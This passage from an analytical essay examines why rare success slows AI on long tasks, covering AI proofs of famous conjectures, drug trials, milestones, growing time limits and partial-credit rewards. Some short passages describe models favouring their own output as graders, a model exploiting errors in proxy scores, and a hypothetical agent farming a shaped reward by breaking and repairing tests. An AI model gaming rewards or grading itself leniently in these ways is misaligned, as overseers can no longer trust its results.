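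The attempts averaged 82%, but none met Epoch's standard, so all would have scored zero under pass/fail grading. This doesn't show that success is rare, because a model that tries 11 tasks once each and fails them all could still have a true success rate as high as 24%. Many of the attempts were also close to the standard, so a modest improvement could make a good number of them succeed.

The lack of an automatic check is the more serious obstacle, because more attempts would help only if someone could tell which was best. Epoch's staff graded the work by hand, and the models were poor substitutes as graders. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work. If developers used a model with that bias as the verifier, it would reward its own habits. The models also reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

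### Open problems in mathematics

AI solved several famous open problems in mathematics within a few months. The reward for solving an open problem is about as sparse as a reward can be, since a proof is either complete or not and nobody has produced one before. If rare success were a firm limit, AI should have needed much longer to solve these problems.

In February 2026, OpenAI tried an internal model on First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems whose authors already had solutions. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that at least a couple of the problems had been open for years, and that experts must review an answer to establish whether it is correct. In May, another OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine calls this result the first historically significant proof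 by an AI model.

On 1 August, OpenAI published ten results on problems where progress had stalled for at least a decade. Each came with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In September, OpenAI's internal model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can predict an infinite speed. On 6 October, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, also with a Lean version. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which each rule links two variables, so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. The conjecture is that it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles in which almost all the rules can hold at once from puzzles in which almost none can. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check.

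A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it together with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the points where the zeta function equals zero lie on a single line, apart from a regular series of known zeros. This tightly limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from the standard estimate.

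#### How the proofs became possible

Training on other problems probably explains much of the Erdős result. OpenAI says the result came from a general-purpose reasoning model, and the proof used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. Mathematicians have proved many theorems at every level of difficulty, and a model can train on those. Many steps in a new proof are no harder than a known theorem. Measuring how much this training contributed would require training a similar model without it.

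Checking along the way also mattered. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis runs to 17 million lines of Lean. If a model wrote that many lines without any checks and got each one right 99.9999% of the time, it would produce an error-free proof once in about 24 million attempts. With a proof checker, the model can correct each lemma (a smaller result needed for the main one) before going on, and it never has to prove a finished lemma again.

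A proof checker can confirm that a lemma is true, but not that it is useful. A model could prove thousands of true lemmas and come no closer to the theorem. To make progress, it needs a good plan or an intermediate result that matters in its own right. One such result for the Riemann hypothesis is the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which only rules out zeros beyond some line to the right of the one Riemann proposed. Mathematicians had been unable to prove even this, but AI proved it by October, and human experts had worked through the proof by the time Quanta Magazine published *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

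The October result was a sign, a month ahead, that AI could make progress on the question, even if the November proof did not build on it. A forecaster who recorded only whether the full hypothesis had been proved would have missed that sign. There was a similar sign in the compiler project, where Claude's compilers passed large test suites before any of them could build Linux.

According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting to one in which two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. An expert and a model succeeded together, so we can't infer from this how often Claude would have succeeded alone.

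The human role in the Navier–Stokes proof is in dispute. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after learning of a method he and Alpöge had used on a related problem. Scientific American reports that OpenAI denied this.

The Unique Games proof is harder to explain as a chain of familiar steps. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof's construction is completely new. The small experiments on reinforcement learning left open whether a model can learn a step it could never perform before. The new construction doesn't settle that question, because the model may have built it from known techniques. But it does show that a model can find a proof's central idea without human examples of it.

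Much less is known about how many attempts failed first than about how the successful ones worked. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), OpenAI put the computing cost of all ten August results at about $2,000, or $200 per result. That figure may leave out failed attempts and problems on which the model made no progress. Understanding AI, the newsletter that published Williams's account, reported that OpenAI had spent millions on Navier–Stokes.

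A company can afford such sums because an open problem needs to be solved only once. In the 20-stage example, one success costs $1.4 million. That is far too much for training, which takes many successes to make a model reliable, but it would be a small price for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

#### What counts as a proof

The October release also showed how much the verifier matters. OpenAI published formal versions of many of its proofs but also released manuscripts in ordinary mathematical prose. The next day it revised fourteen manuscripts and withdrew three others because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. A language model or a tired expert can overlook a wrong sign, but Lean would reject a step that doesn't follow.

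As with proofs about software, people still have to check that the formal statement means what they intend (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). For the Riemann hypothesis, this check took a day. Mathematicians ran several independent proof checkers on the 17 million lines, and two organisations that maintain Lean and its library endorsed the result as a proof of the classical conjecture.

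The proof establishes that the hypothesis is true, but it doesn't give people a readable explanation of why. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge tried to produce a version people could read, but it ran past 250,000 pages and Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Whether AI has completed the task therefore depends on whether the task includes explaining the result, and there is no automatic check for a good explanation.

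#### What the proofs do to the claim

These results refute the simplest version of the claim that rare success delays AI. At the start of 2026, AI had never solved a famous open problem. A forecaster who relied on that record would have expected a long wait, while one who considered only how easy proofs are to check would have been much more accurate. Wei's list of conditions was too strict here, since a complete proof of a conjecture doesn't provide the continuous reward that the fifth condition requires.

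Some of the other results allow partial progress to be measured. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* includes better upper limits on how densely spheres can fill space and on the size of error-correcting codes. These limits can improve a little at a time, as with the hexagon packing that AlphaEvolve worked on. But the paper also includes the construction of a non-sofic group, which no one had proved to exist, and a partial construction would not have counted.

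The list of solved problems is also selective. Companies announce the problems their models solve and rarely announce the failures, so the successes don't show what share of open problems AI can now solve, or that a model could solve a chosen problem by a given date. Still, selective reporting doesn't account for AI's success on the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had singled out long before AI solved it.

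Nobody could train a model by rewarding its successful proofs of the Riemann hypothesis, because there were none. But the model didn't need that training, because it could practise on other theorems, check each step, resume from finished lemmas and work with an expert on the plan. The claim should therefore cover only tasks that lack most of these advantages, and a record of zero successes should count for little on other tasks.

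### From a hypothesis to a drug

Laboratory science lacks several of those advantages, as the history of the drug rentosertib shows. Insilico Medicine, an AI drug discovery company, developed it for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Early on, one AI system picked out a protein called TNIK as a target, and another designed molecules to block it.

*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren et al., 2024) reports that this early work took about 18 months. Insilico announced its candidate drug in early 2021, but the first results on patients arrived nearly four years later, in late 2024. AI could speed up the search for a molecule but not the patients' response to it.

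The table lists the project's stages in order. The costs are rough values for drug development in general, and the times for stages with human participants include recruitment.

| Stage | How researchers check it | Time | Cost | Noise | Restart from this point? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a target | Patient data and tests on cells | Weeks to months | Thousands of dollars or more | High: a link to the disease may not be a cause | Yes |
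| Design a molecule | Make it and test it on the protein and on cells | Weeks per molecule | Thousands of dollars | Moderate | Yes, from stored samples |
| Test it in animals | Compare treated and untreated animals | Months | Tens of thousands of dollars or more | High: animals often respond differently from people | Only with new animals |
| Phase 1 trial | Give it to 78 healthy volunteers | About a year | Millions of dollars | Low for common side effects, high for rare ones | Only with new volunteers |
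| Phase 2a trial | Give it to patients for 12 weeks | Over a year | About $10 million | High | Only with new patients |
| Larger trials | Compare hundreds of patients or more | Years | Tens of millions of dollars or more | Lower | Only with new patients |

The phase 2a trial shows that even an expensive check can be very noisy. Xu and colleagues (2025), in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, gave 71 patients either a placebo or the drug on one of three dosing schedules. The trial mainly tested safety, but it also measured how much air patients could breathe out after a deep breath. That volume rose by an average of 98 millilitres at the highest dose and fell by an average of 20 on the placebo.

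Each group had only 17 or 18 patients. Xu and colleagues' margins of error for the two groups imply that the difference of about 119 millilitres could be off by roughly 130 in either direction. The result is promising, but chance could still explain it. Halving the margin would take about four times as many patients. This project took years to produce an uncertain result, whereas a failed proof attempt can be definitively rejected in minutes.

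Success itself is not especially rare. *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020* (2021), a report by the trade association BIO and partners, multiplies the chances of passing each stage:

0.520 × 0.289 × 0.578 × 0.906 ≈ 0.079

The four numbers are the chances of passing phase 1, phase 2 and phase 3 and then winning approval, so about one in 13 drugs that enter human trials reaches the market. That success rate is almost the same as in the five-stage example and far higher than in the 20-stage one. However, these projects are led by humans, and the rate leaves out the many ideas that fail before human trials.

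A drug takes about ten years on average to get from phase 1 to approval, so a single group of 16 attempts would take a decade, and it could cost more than a billion dollars. No company could run as many drug trials as CANOPY used attempts at digital chores, so a model can't learn drug development from approvals the same way.

Developers can train on the early checks instead, such as how strongly a molecule binds to a protein. These are much faster, and a computer can estimate some of them without any experiment. But they predict success in patients only weakly. Phase 2, where researchers first look seriously for a benefit, has the lowest pass rate of the four stages, even though every drug that reaches it passed earlier tests. A model trained heavily on such estimates might learn to exploit their errors, and developers would discover this only years later.

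AI-run laboratories do best when an early test directly measures the final goal. *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis*, published in February 2026 by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, describes one example. Cell-free synthesis makes proteins using the working contents of cells rather than living cells. GPT-5 proposed mixtures of ingredients, robots tested them, and the model used the results to propose the next batch. Over six rounds, the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures and cut the cost of producing the target protein by 40%.

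Every mixture in that experiment yielded a measurable amount of protein, so even a poor one gave the model useful data. The robots could also test hundreds of mixtures at once and repeat any that gave an odd result. The experiment is good evidence that AI can optimise a laboratory process when each attempt quickly gets a graded score, but it is weak evidence about end-to-end science, because people chose the question and the measurement, and the team used only one test protein.

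Models also struggle with scientific work that needs no laboratory. GDPx, a benchmark by the research firm SemiAnalysis, covers 11 domains, including biology, materials science and AI research. The best model scored 12% when Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) introduced the benchmark in *GDPx* on 2 November. Stronger models have appeared since, and the overall score doesn't show how the best model did in biology alone. But the result suggests that slow experiments are not the only obstacle to autonomous AI science.

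### Verdicts

The table applies the six questions to each kind of research. For laboratory science, the answers refer to drug development, which is slower and more expensive than most experiments.

| Question | AI research | Mathematics | Drug development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is success checkable? | Yes for code and training speed; poorly for ideas | Yes, if the formal statement is right | Yes, in large trials |
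| Only at the end? | Rarely for short tasks; partly for large training runs | No, each lemma is checkable | No, but early checks are weak |
| Is the success rate near zero? | No for delegated tasks of two to eight hours; unknown from end to end | Yes for famous problems until 2026 | No, about 8% from phase 1 to approval, with people in charge |
| Does nothing earlier predict success? | Results on small models do | Weaker theorems sometimes do | Tests on cells and animals do, poorly |
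| Are attempts expensive or impossible to restart? | Only for large training runs | Usually not | Yes |
| Is the skill absent from shorter tasks? | Perhaps, for judgment | Mostly not | Partly |

Agents already succeed often on AI research tasks with a clear outcome, so forecasts for those tasks should follow measured success rates. The main obstacle is work that has no clear test of success, such as choosing a research direction. This work needs a separate forecast, which will depend on whether models can learn to judge ideas from limited human feedback or from experiments on small models.

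AI success in mathematics is not generally rare currently. A particular conjecture may still go unproved for a long time if it needs an idea that no related problem leads to, but AI's failure to prove it so far is weak evidence that it will remain unproved for long. Theorems that mathematicians can state precisely in Lean are among the tasks least likely to face a long delay.

The main obstacle in drug development is that checks are slow, expensive and noisy. Better models may raise the share of drugs that succeed by choosing more promising targets and molecules, but confirming each success will still take years unless trials become shorter. Laboratory work with quick, graded measurements, such as finding a cheaper mixture for making a protein, is much closer to software than to drug trials.

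## Shortening the task with subgoals and growing time limits

When almost no attempt at a long task succeeds, developers can cut the task into shorter ones that succeed more often. The h-DQN program did this in Montezuma's Revenge, with ladders and keys as goals. For a software migration, the procedure might be:

1. Choose subgoals, such as having every customer record in the new database.
2. Write a check for each subgoal.
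3. Have the model attempt the first subgoal until an attempt passes the check, then save the state of the project.
4. Start attempts at the next subgoal from the saved state, and continue this way to the end.

A subgoal with a check and a saved state is a milestone.

### The saving from four milestones

In the 20-stage example, the model gets each stage right 60% of the time, so one success takes about 27,000 attempts. Suppose developers put a milestone after every fifth stage, with the last milestone being the finished result. The model completes a five-stage segment with probability 0.6⁵, or 7.8%, so each segment takes about 13 tries. All four segments take about 51 tries, each a quarter as long as a full attempt. Together they equal about 13 full attempts and cost about $640 instead of $1.4 million.

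For *n* stages with stage reliability *q*, cut into *k* equal segments, the cost in full attempts is

*k* × (1/*q*)ⁿᐟᵏ × (1/*k*) = (1/*q*)ⁿᐟᵏ

The number of segments divides the exponent, so the first split saves the most attempts. A single milestone halfway through the task reduces the work needed from 27,000 full attempts to 165.

Milestones also make training possible. A group of 16 tries at a five-stage segment is usable 73% of the time, compared with 0.06% for the whole task. The model can start training on the whole task before it has mastered the segments. If its success rate on each segment rises from 8% to 50%, it will complete all four in a row about once in 16 attempts.

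### Faulty states that pass the check

These figures assume that every check is right. In the migration, a check might count the customer records but miss that some dates have shifted by a day, and the error might surface only when the new system calculates a bill. If a fifth of the states that pass the check at each of the three intermediate milestones are faulty, only about half of the runs (0.8³) reach the last stretch without a fault.

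A faulty state is also hard to tell from bad luck. Even from a sound state, the model would fail the last segment 37 times in a row about 5% of the time. A team may therefore spend dozens of tries on a state from which nobody could finish the task.

Adding milestones makes each segment easier but gives faults more chances to go undetected. The table shows both effects for the 20-stage task, assuming that one in five passed states is faulty regardless of milestone spacing. The last column divides the number of tries by the share of sound runs, so it leaves out extra tries from faulty states.

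| Segments | Cost with perfect checks (full attempts) | Runs that reach the last segment sound | Approximate cost per sound result (full attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27,000 | 100% | 27,000 |
| 2 | 165 | 80% | 210 |
| 4 | 13 | 51% | 25 |
| 5 | 8 | 41% | 19 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 13% | 21 |
| 20 | 1.7 | 1.4% | 116 |

Robot training shows a similar pattern. In *StructRL* (2026), a language model divided robot tasks into more and more subtasks, and the success rate rose at first and then fell. Going from an average of 5 subtasks to 52 lowered it by 10 to 17 percentage points, depending on task length. For this test, the researchers dropped their usual requirement that each subtask be verifiable and represent progress, so the decline may be due more to bad subtasks than to the number of subtasks.

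A state can also pass an accurate check and still be a bad place to continue from. A database format chosen at stage 3 might work until stage 18, when it turns out to be too slow. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives mathematical examples in which models that learn from short segments of recorded attempts fail, even with unlimited data, because a decision has consequences beyond the end of its segment.

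### Whether shorter tasks train better

Real tasks usually get harder in other ways as they get longer, so it is difficult to tell how much length itself matters. In *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of length by building tasks that required the same rules and reasoning but different numbers of actions. Greater length alone made training severely unstable.

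Longer tasks are harder to learn partly because successes become rarer and partly because it's harder to identify which actions caused a failure. If training rewards only the final result, a model that fails after making 49 good moves and one bad one learns to avoid all 50. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* splits each attempt into segments at milestones, so that a late failure doesn't count against correct early actions.

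Kim and colleagues tried two ways to shorten the tasks, setting subgoals and bundling several steps into one larger action. In Sudoku, according to WisPaper's *The Hidden Wall* (2026), a subgoal might be to complete one three-by-three block, and a larger action fills in several cells in one turn. The lay summary of *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* reports more stable training and better results on Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation.

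The trained models could often handle longer versions without further training. WisPaper reports that a model trained on Sudokus with 20 to 30 empty cells could solve some with 45. The multiplication rule makes this plausible. A model that fills in each cell correctly 98% of the time will finish a puzzle with 25 empty cells 60% of the time and one with 45 cells 40% of the time. But the models struggled when a puzzle required a solving technique missing from their training.

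*State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) reports a less encouraging result. A small model learned by imitation to complete four-stage workflows perfectly, but it completed only 25% of eight-stage workflows and no 16-stage ones. Even when the researchers gave it correct results for all earlier stages, its accuracy on stages after the fourth was only 69% in the eight-stage workflows and 50% in the 16-stage ones.

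These figures roughly explain the failures. If the first four stages still went perfectly, four more at 69% each would give a success rate of 22%, and twelve more at 50% each would give about 0.03%. The later stages were harder for the model even when everything before them was correct, perhaps because it had to keep track of more earlier results. A forecaster therefore shouldn't assume that reliability measured on a short task will hold at stage 15 of a long one. Training directly on the longer workflows improved the results, but it used correct examples, which a team may not have for a task that nobody has completed.

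Restarting an attempt partway can save computing time. In *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* (2026), a model reviews its worst attempts, picks a turning point in each, and retries only what came after it. On ScienceWorld, a simulated science laboratory where attempts averaged about 33 turns, each training step took 11% less time than in ordinary training, even though the model made more attempts. On three shorter tasks, reviewing and grading took more time than the restarts saved, and each step took 1.6 to 2.4 times as long as in ordinary training.

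### Limits that grow during training

Instead of choosing milestones, a team can limit the length of each attempt and raise the limit as the model improves. *AgentGym-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on agents that search for information, browse websites, play text games and run simulated experiments. A search agent limited to 10 turns improved quickly at first, but its performance then collapsed. Training was stable with a limit of 5, but the agent stopped improving at a lower level. When the team started with a low limit and raised it in steps, the agent ended up better than with either fixed limit.

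Growing the time limits helped much less than reinforcement learning itself. On the simulated experiments, a model with 7 billion parameters scored 1.5% before training, 50.5% after ordinary training, and 57% after training with growing limits. On TextCraft, a game of making objects from ingredients, it scored 42%, 89% and 91%. Of the trained models, only the one with growing limits solved any of TextCraft's deepest tasks, but judging by the percentages, it solved just one of three.

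Growing time limits didn't help with every task. All three of the team's trained models scored zero on a group of tasks about mixing chemicals, while OpenAI's o3 scored 40%. Judging by the percentages, there were probably only five such tasks, but the result is what we would expect if a longer limit gives a model more time but not a skill it lacks.

The best limit depends on the task. *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) found that web agents with a fixed limit of 20 actions learned slowly and noisily, but on complex sites that required exploration, they still did better than agents with shorter limits. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) replaces the fixed schedule with a limit that adjusts to the model's recent attempts. The limit settled in the same range whether it started too high or too low.

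Training for longer attempts can also teach a model to carry on when it should stop. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026), a model trained at a length setting of 8K solved a text-editing task in five of eight attempts, while one trained at 16K solved it in three of eight and took nearly twice as many steps. Eight attempts are too few to rule out chance, but the researchers could see what went wrong on another task. The 16K model often wrote a working script, then broke it while trying to fix a minor formatting problem.

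#### KLong and tasks of twelve hours

*KLong* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) has the longest tasks in this line of work. It trained a 106-billion-parameter model to reproduce AI research papers. The model reads a paper, writes the code and runs the experiments. A full attempt can take more than 12 hours and produce more text than the model can read at once.

The researchers first trained the model to imitate thousands of long attempts by Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet, cutting each into overlapping pieces short enough for the model to read. Every piece began with the task and the part in which Claude read the paper, so the goal was always in the model's input. They then used reinforcement learning, raising the time limit from two hours to four and then to six. When time ran out, another language model graded the unfinished work against a detailed list of requirements.

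The table shows average scores on PaperBench, a benchmark of 20 papers to reproduce.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| General training only | 38.6 |
| With imitation of split attempts | 55.9 |
| With reinforcement learning, two-hour limit | 57.3 |
| With the limit raised to four hours | 58.7 |
| With the limit raised to six hours | 62.6 |

Imitation accounts for 17 of the 24 points gained. It lengthened the average attempt from 115 turns to 733, and from 1.5 hours to 8.9. Reinforcement learning with rising time limits added almost 7 points. Liu and colleagues did not report a run that used a six-hour limit from the start, so this second gain might come from more training rather than from raising the limit gradually.

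Reinforcement learning also brought only small gains on other benchmarks. The number of tasks solved rose from 304 to 314 out of 500 on SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, and from 7 to 8 out of 48 on a set of difficult terminal tasks. The relative gain was larger on security tasks, where the number solved rose from 15 to 23 out of 300.

KLong could learn from a two-hour attempt at a 12-hour task only because the grader gave partial credit. If the grader had rewarded only complete reproductions, nearly every attempt that ran out of time would have scored zero. Growing time limits can therefore solve the problem of rare success only if the grader gives partial credit or the model can finish some tasks within the early limits, as Xi and colleagues' agents could.

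### Whether months of work are a bundle of shorter tasks

Cotra argued in March 2026 that large projects are easier to divide than small ones. Nobody could usefully divide an hour of debugging among several people, because each step depends on everything before it. An eight-hour task, such as writing a simple browser game, has recognisable parts, but someone working on the game's rules keeps having to change the graphics. A month-long project is fairly easy to divide, and people nearly always break projects of several years into milestones for a team. Cotra therefore suggests that most software projects of many months may be collections of tasks that each take a few weeks.

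If this were entirely true, agents that could reliably complete 80-hour tasks could make continuous progress on a project of any size. Manager agents would spend their time dividing the goal into parts, other agents would complete the parts, and good records would mean that no agent had to remember the whole project.

Cotra doubts that dividing long projects into smaller tasks would fully work. People on large projects benefit from an understanding of the whole that their task lists don't capture. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that a team could do without that understanding might take two months. By METR's November figures, the best models complete a 40-hour task only about half the time, so they may not be able to do that kind of planning. But agents are cheap and patient enough to write far more documentation than people would.

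One of Cotra's colleagues proposed measuring difficulty instead by the calendar time a large human team would need. By this measure, a project that would take one person a year but a team two weeks is much easier than one that would take either of them a year.

The C compiler built by Carlini's agents and the web browser built by Cursor's agents support much of Cotra's argument. But compilers and browsers have well-known parts, so the agents didn't have to discover how to divide the work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* similarly puts easily checked software tasks that don't need new ideas in a separate category.

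Smaller experiments show that dividing a task between agents can make them less likely to complete it. In *CooperBench* (2026), two agents each added a feature to the same program. Agents based on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 25% of the time, about half as often as a single agent that built both features. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) likewise uses a single agent with all the requirements as the target for teams, although collecting everyone's requests in one place is impractical on large projects.

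*Passes Alone, Fails Together* (2026) isolates one cause. One agent changes how a function works while another writes code that relies on the old behaviour. Each change passes the tests alone, and the two merge without a text conflict, but the combined program fails. The researchers built tasks to provoke this failure, and it occurred in 97% of them. When an agent could see the other's finished change, 82% of the failures disappeared. The researchers found few unresolved conflicts of this kind in the history of real projects, where people had reviewed the changes, so the 97% is weak evidence of how common they are.

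These are faulty milestones like those in the table above, because each part passes its own check and the fault appears only later. If every added part halved the chance of success, as in the two-agent experiment, a project with 16 parts would succeed about once in 33,000 attempts. Carlini's compiler did much better, probably because the agents kept testing the combined program and repairing what broke.

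Better organisation also reduces the cost. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, July 2026) compared an older and a newer version of Cursor's system on building the database program SQLite from scratch. The newer version produced similar quality at a fraction of the cost, which Cursor attributes to better coordination. But SQLite's design is already well known, so this is another project whose parts people could list in advance.

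The evidence supports a limited version of Cotra's claim. Agents can already carry out projects much longer than any single task they can reliably complete, if the parts are known and they can test the combined result often. The evidence doesn't yet show that they can divide an unfamiliar project well.

### Tasks whose subgoals are known only afterwards

This approach is hard to apply to some tasks because nobody can name the useful subgoals until someone has found the solution. A beginner with a Rubik's cube might aim to complete one face, but will have to break it up again if its edges don't match the neighbouring sides. Solving the cube layer by layer works well, but someone had to discover that method first.

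Cotra's possible exception is a mathematician who works on a hard conjecture for a year before a breakthrough. Some conjectures have milestones that are obvious in advance. For example, mathematicians have long known that the quasi-Riemann hypothesis is a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, so proving it was an obvious milestone. But few people would have listed the ideas behind the disproof of Erdős's conjecture as a milestone beforehand, because they came from a distant branch of mathematics.

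Not knowing the subgoals can cancel most of the saving. Suppose the 20-stage task has ten plausible candidates for each of its three milestones, only one in each set leads to a solution, and the team can't tell that a choice was wrong until the end. Trying all 1,000 possible plans, at 13 full attempts each, would take 13,000 full attempts, about half as many as using no milestones. If the team could recognise each wrong choice at the next milestone, it would have at most 30 candidates to test.

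A model can learn to propose its own subgoals. In *HiMAC* (2026), a model first writes a plan as a list of subgoals and then carries it out step by step. Training alternates between planning and execution. Execution stays fixed while the model learns to plan, so training favours plans that the model can complete. This can help when some plans already work, but if every plan fails and only the final result earns a reward, the planner has no successes to learn from either.

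A forecaster can test for this problem before any model attempts the task. Several experts independently list the milestones they expect. Experts who don't know the solutions do the same for similar problems that people have already solved. If the experts' lists agree and the known solutions passed through most of the listed milestones, dividing the task will probably help. If every list missed the decisive step in past solutions, the forecast should not assume that milestones will help.

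## Giving partial credit to attempts that fail

Some tasks are hard to cut into milestones with saved states. Developers can leave such a task at full length and score each failed attempt by how far it got. The model can then learn from differences between attempts even when none succeeds.

Suppose all eight attempts at a software task fail, but four pass 60% of the tests and four pass 20%. With an outcome reward, every attempt scores zero and the model learns nothing. If the reward is instead the share of tests passed, the mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.2, so GRPO gives the better attempts a weight of +1 and the worse ones −1.

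Partial credit can also come from a rubric, a list of criteria that another model checks one by one. Process rewards depend on whether each step is correct. A learned value estimate predicts how likely an unfinished attempt is to succeed. Hindsight credit is assigned by starting from a successful ending and identifying which earlier steps led to it.

| Source of credit | What it needs | Tasks that could supply it | Useful if every attempt fails? |
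|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tests passed | Many separate tests | Compilers, ports, data pipelines | Yes |
| Rubric | Criteria and a model to grade them | Paper replication, research reports | Yes |
| Process reward | A check on each step | Formal proofs, calculations | Yes |
| Learned value estimate | Past successes and failures | Routine software repairs, drug candidates with trial records | Not until some attempts succeed |
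| Hindsight credit | A successful attempt | Research tasks that agents sometimes complete | No |

### Why passing more tests may not help

The share of tests passed is the easiest kind of partial credit to compute. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared it with a pass-or-fail reward across several base models and algorithms. The pass-rate reward gave the models more to learn from but did not reliably improve their final performance.

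They found that the share of tests passed is a poor measure of how close a program is to being correct. A program that handles the common cases with crude shortcuts might pass 60% of the tests, and so might a well-designed program with one serious bug. Training reinforces both equally, although they need different changes, and the resulting updates can partly cancel out.

GRPO can also exaggerate tiny differences. If four attempts pass 41% of the tests and four pass 40%, their weights are again +1 and −1, because the algorithm divides by the standard deviation.

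*Beyond Binary* (2026) reports that rewarding only the share of tests passed worked less well than an ordinary outcome reward, especially on harder benchmarks. Its own method gives difficult tests more weight, makes a further statistical correction and adds the outcome reward. CANOPY also found that rewarding the share of tests passed slightly reduced performance, though T1's less controlled comparison suggests the opposite.

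### Bonuses that leave the best strategy unchanged

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 how to add bonuses without changing which strategies are best. Their method, potential-based shaping, assigns a number Φ(*s*), the potential, to every state *s* of a task. A step from state *s* to state *s*′ then earns the bonus

*F*(*s*, *s*′) = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

Here γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 1, the intermediate potentials cancel, and the bonuses over a whole attempt add up to the final potential minus the starting potential. If every end state also has a potential of zero, all attempts from the same starting point get the same total bonus, so the bonus doesn't change their ranking.

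Other bonuses can make a worse strategy optimal. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for finishing a port and 0.1 whenever a failing test starts to pass. It can earn 2 points by breaking and repairing the same test twenty times, which is more than it earns for finishing the port. With a potential of 0.1 for each passing test, breaking a test would subtract 0.1 and repairing it would add 0.1, so the agent would gain nothing from the cycle.

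Partial credit can also reward the wrong strategy without any such loop. Suppose an agent can either patch an old program or redesign it. The patched program always passes 90% of the tests. The redesigned program passes all of them 30% of the time and only 40% of them otherwise. If the reward is 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise, the redesign averages 0.3 and the patch gets 0. If the reward is the share of tests passed, the patch gets 0.9 and the redesign averages 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58, so training would favour the patch even though it never completes the task.

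Potential-based shaping avoids both problems, but it doesn't give failed attempts any lasting credit. An attempt that completes 19 of 20 stages loses all its bonuses when it ends, so it gets the same total as an attempt that failed immediately. GRPO compares totals, so it would still learn nothing from a group of failures. Shaping can help algorithms that learn from each step separately, as DQN did. GRPO can learn from whole failed attempts only if they keep some credit, and then the 1999 guarantee no longer applies.

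### Progressive point matching

Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, let failed attempts keep their credit but ensure that no failure can earn as much as a success. Their method needs one reference solution for each task:

1. A language model lists the reasoning points in the reference solution. These are intermediate results, and the last one is the final answer.
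2. It also records which points make others unnecessary to check.
3. The model in training attempts the task, and the program divides the attempt into segments. These are either turns or chunks of equal length.
4. A judge, usually another language model, counts the points that the attempt has reached by the end of each segment.
5. Each segment earns the increase in that count.

If φₖ is the count after segment *k*, the reward for the segment is

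*r*ₖ = φₖ − φₖ₋₁

One of their problems asks how many public high schools a fictional town has. The points include finding that the town has 8 private middle schools, that the total is therefore *x* + 8, and that *x* is 3 because the total is 11. An attempt that reaches *x* + 8 and then goes wrong still earns credit for the segments before the mistake.

A correct answer has to earn full credit, or the method would penalise better solutions. Suppose a reference solution has ten points. An attempt that finds a shortcut might reach only three of them, including the answer, and would score lower than a failed attempt that reaches nine. Fu and colleagues therefore also count a point as reached if the attempt has reached every point that depends on it. Since every point leads to the answer, a correct answer earns all ten.

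The segment rewards add up to the final count, which is at its maximum only if the attempt reached the answer. So if some strategy always reaches the answer, the best strategies are the same as with an outcome reward. The example of the old program, where no strategy succeeds more than 30% of the time, doesn't meet this condition, so this method could still favour the patch.

#### How credit per segment strengthens the signal

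The main theorem concerns the signal-to-noise ratio of a training update, which is its average size divided by how much it varies by chance. Suppose a task has *n* points, and a model reaches each one with probability *p*, given that it has reached the points before it. The ratio then depends on *n* as follows:

- With an outcome reward, it is proportional to *p*ⁿᐟ².
- If the whole attempt gets credit for the number of points reached, it is proportional to 1/√*n*.
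- If each segment gets its own credit, it falls no faster than 1/log *n*.

The last two results require that success on different points isn't too strongly correlated. The first follows from how rare success is. An attempt succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ, so the average update shrinks roughly in proportion to *p*ⁿ, but its standard deviation shrinks only with the square root of *p*ⁿ. The ratio of the average to the standard deviation therefore shrinks roughly in proportion to *p*ⁿᐟ².

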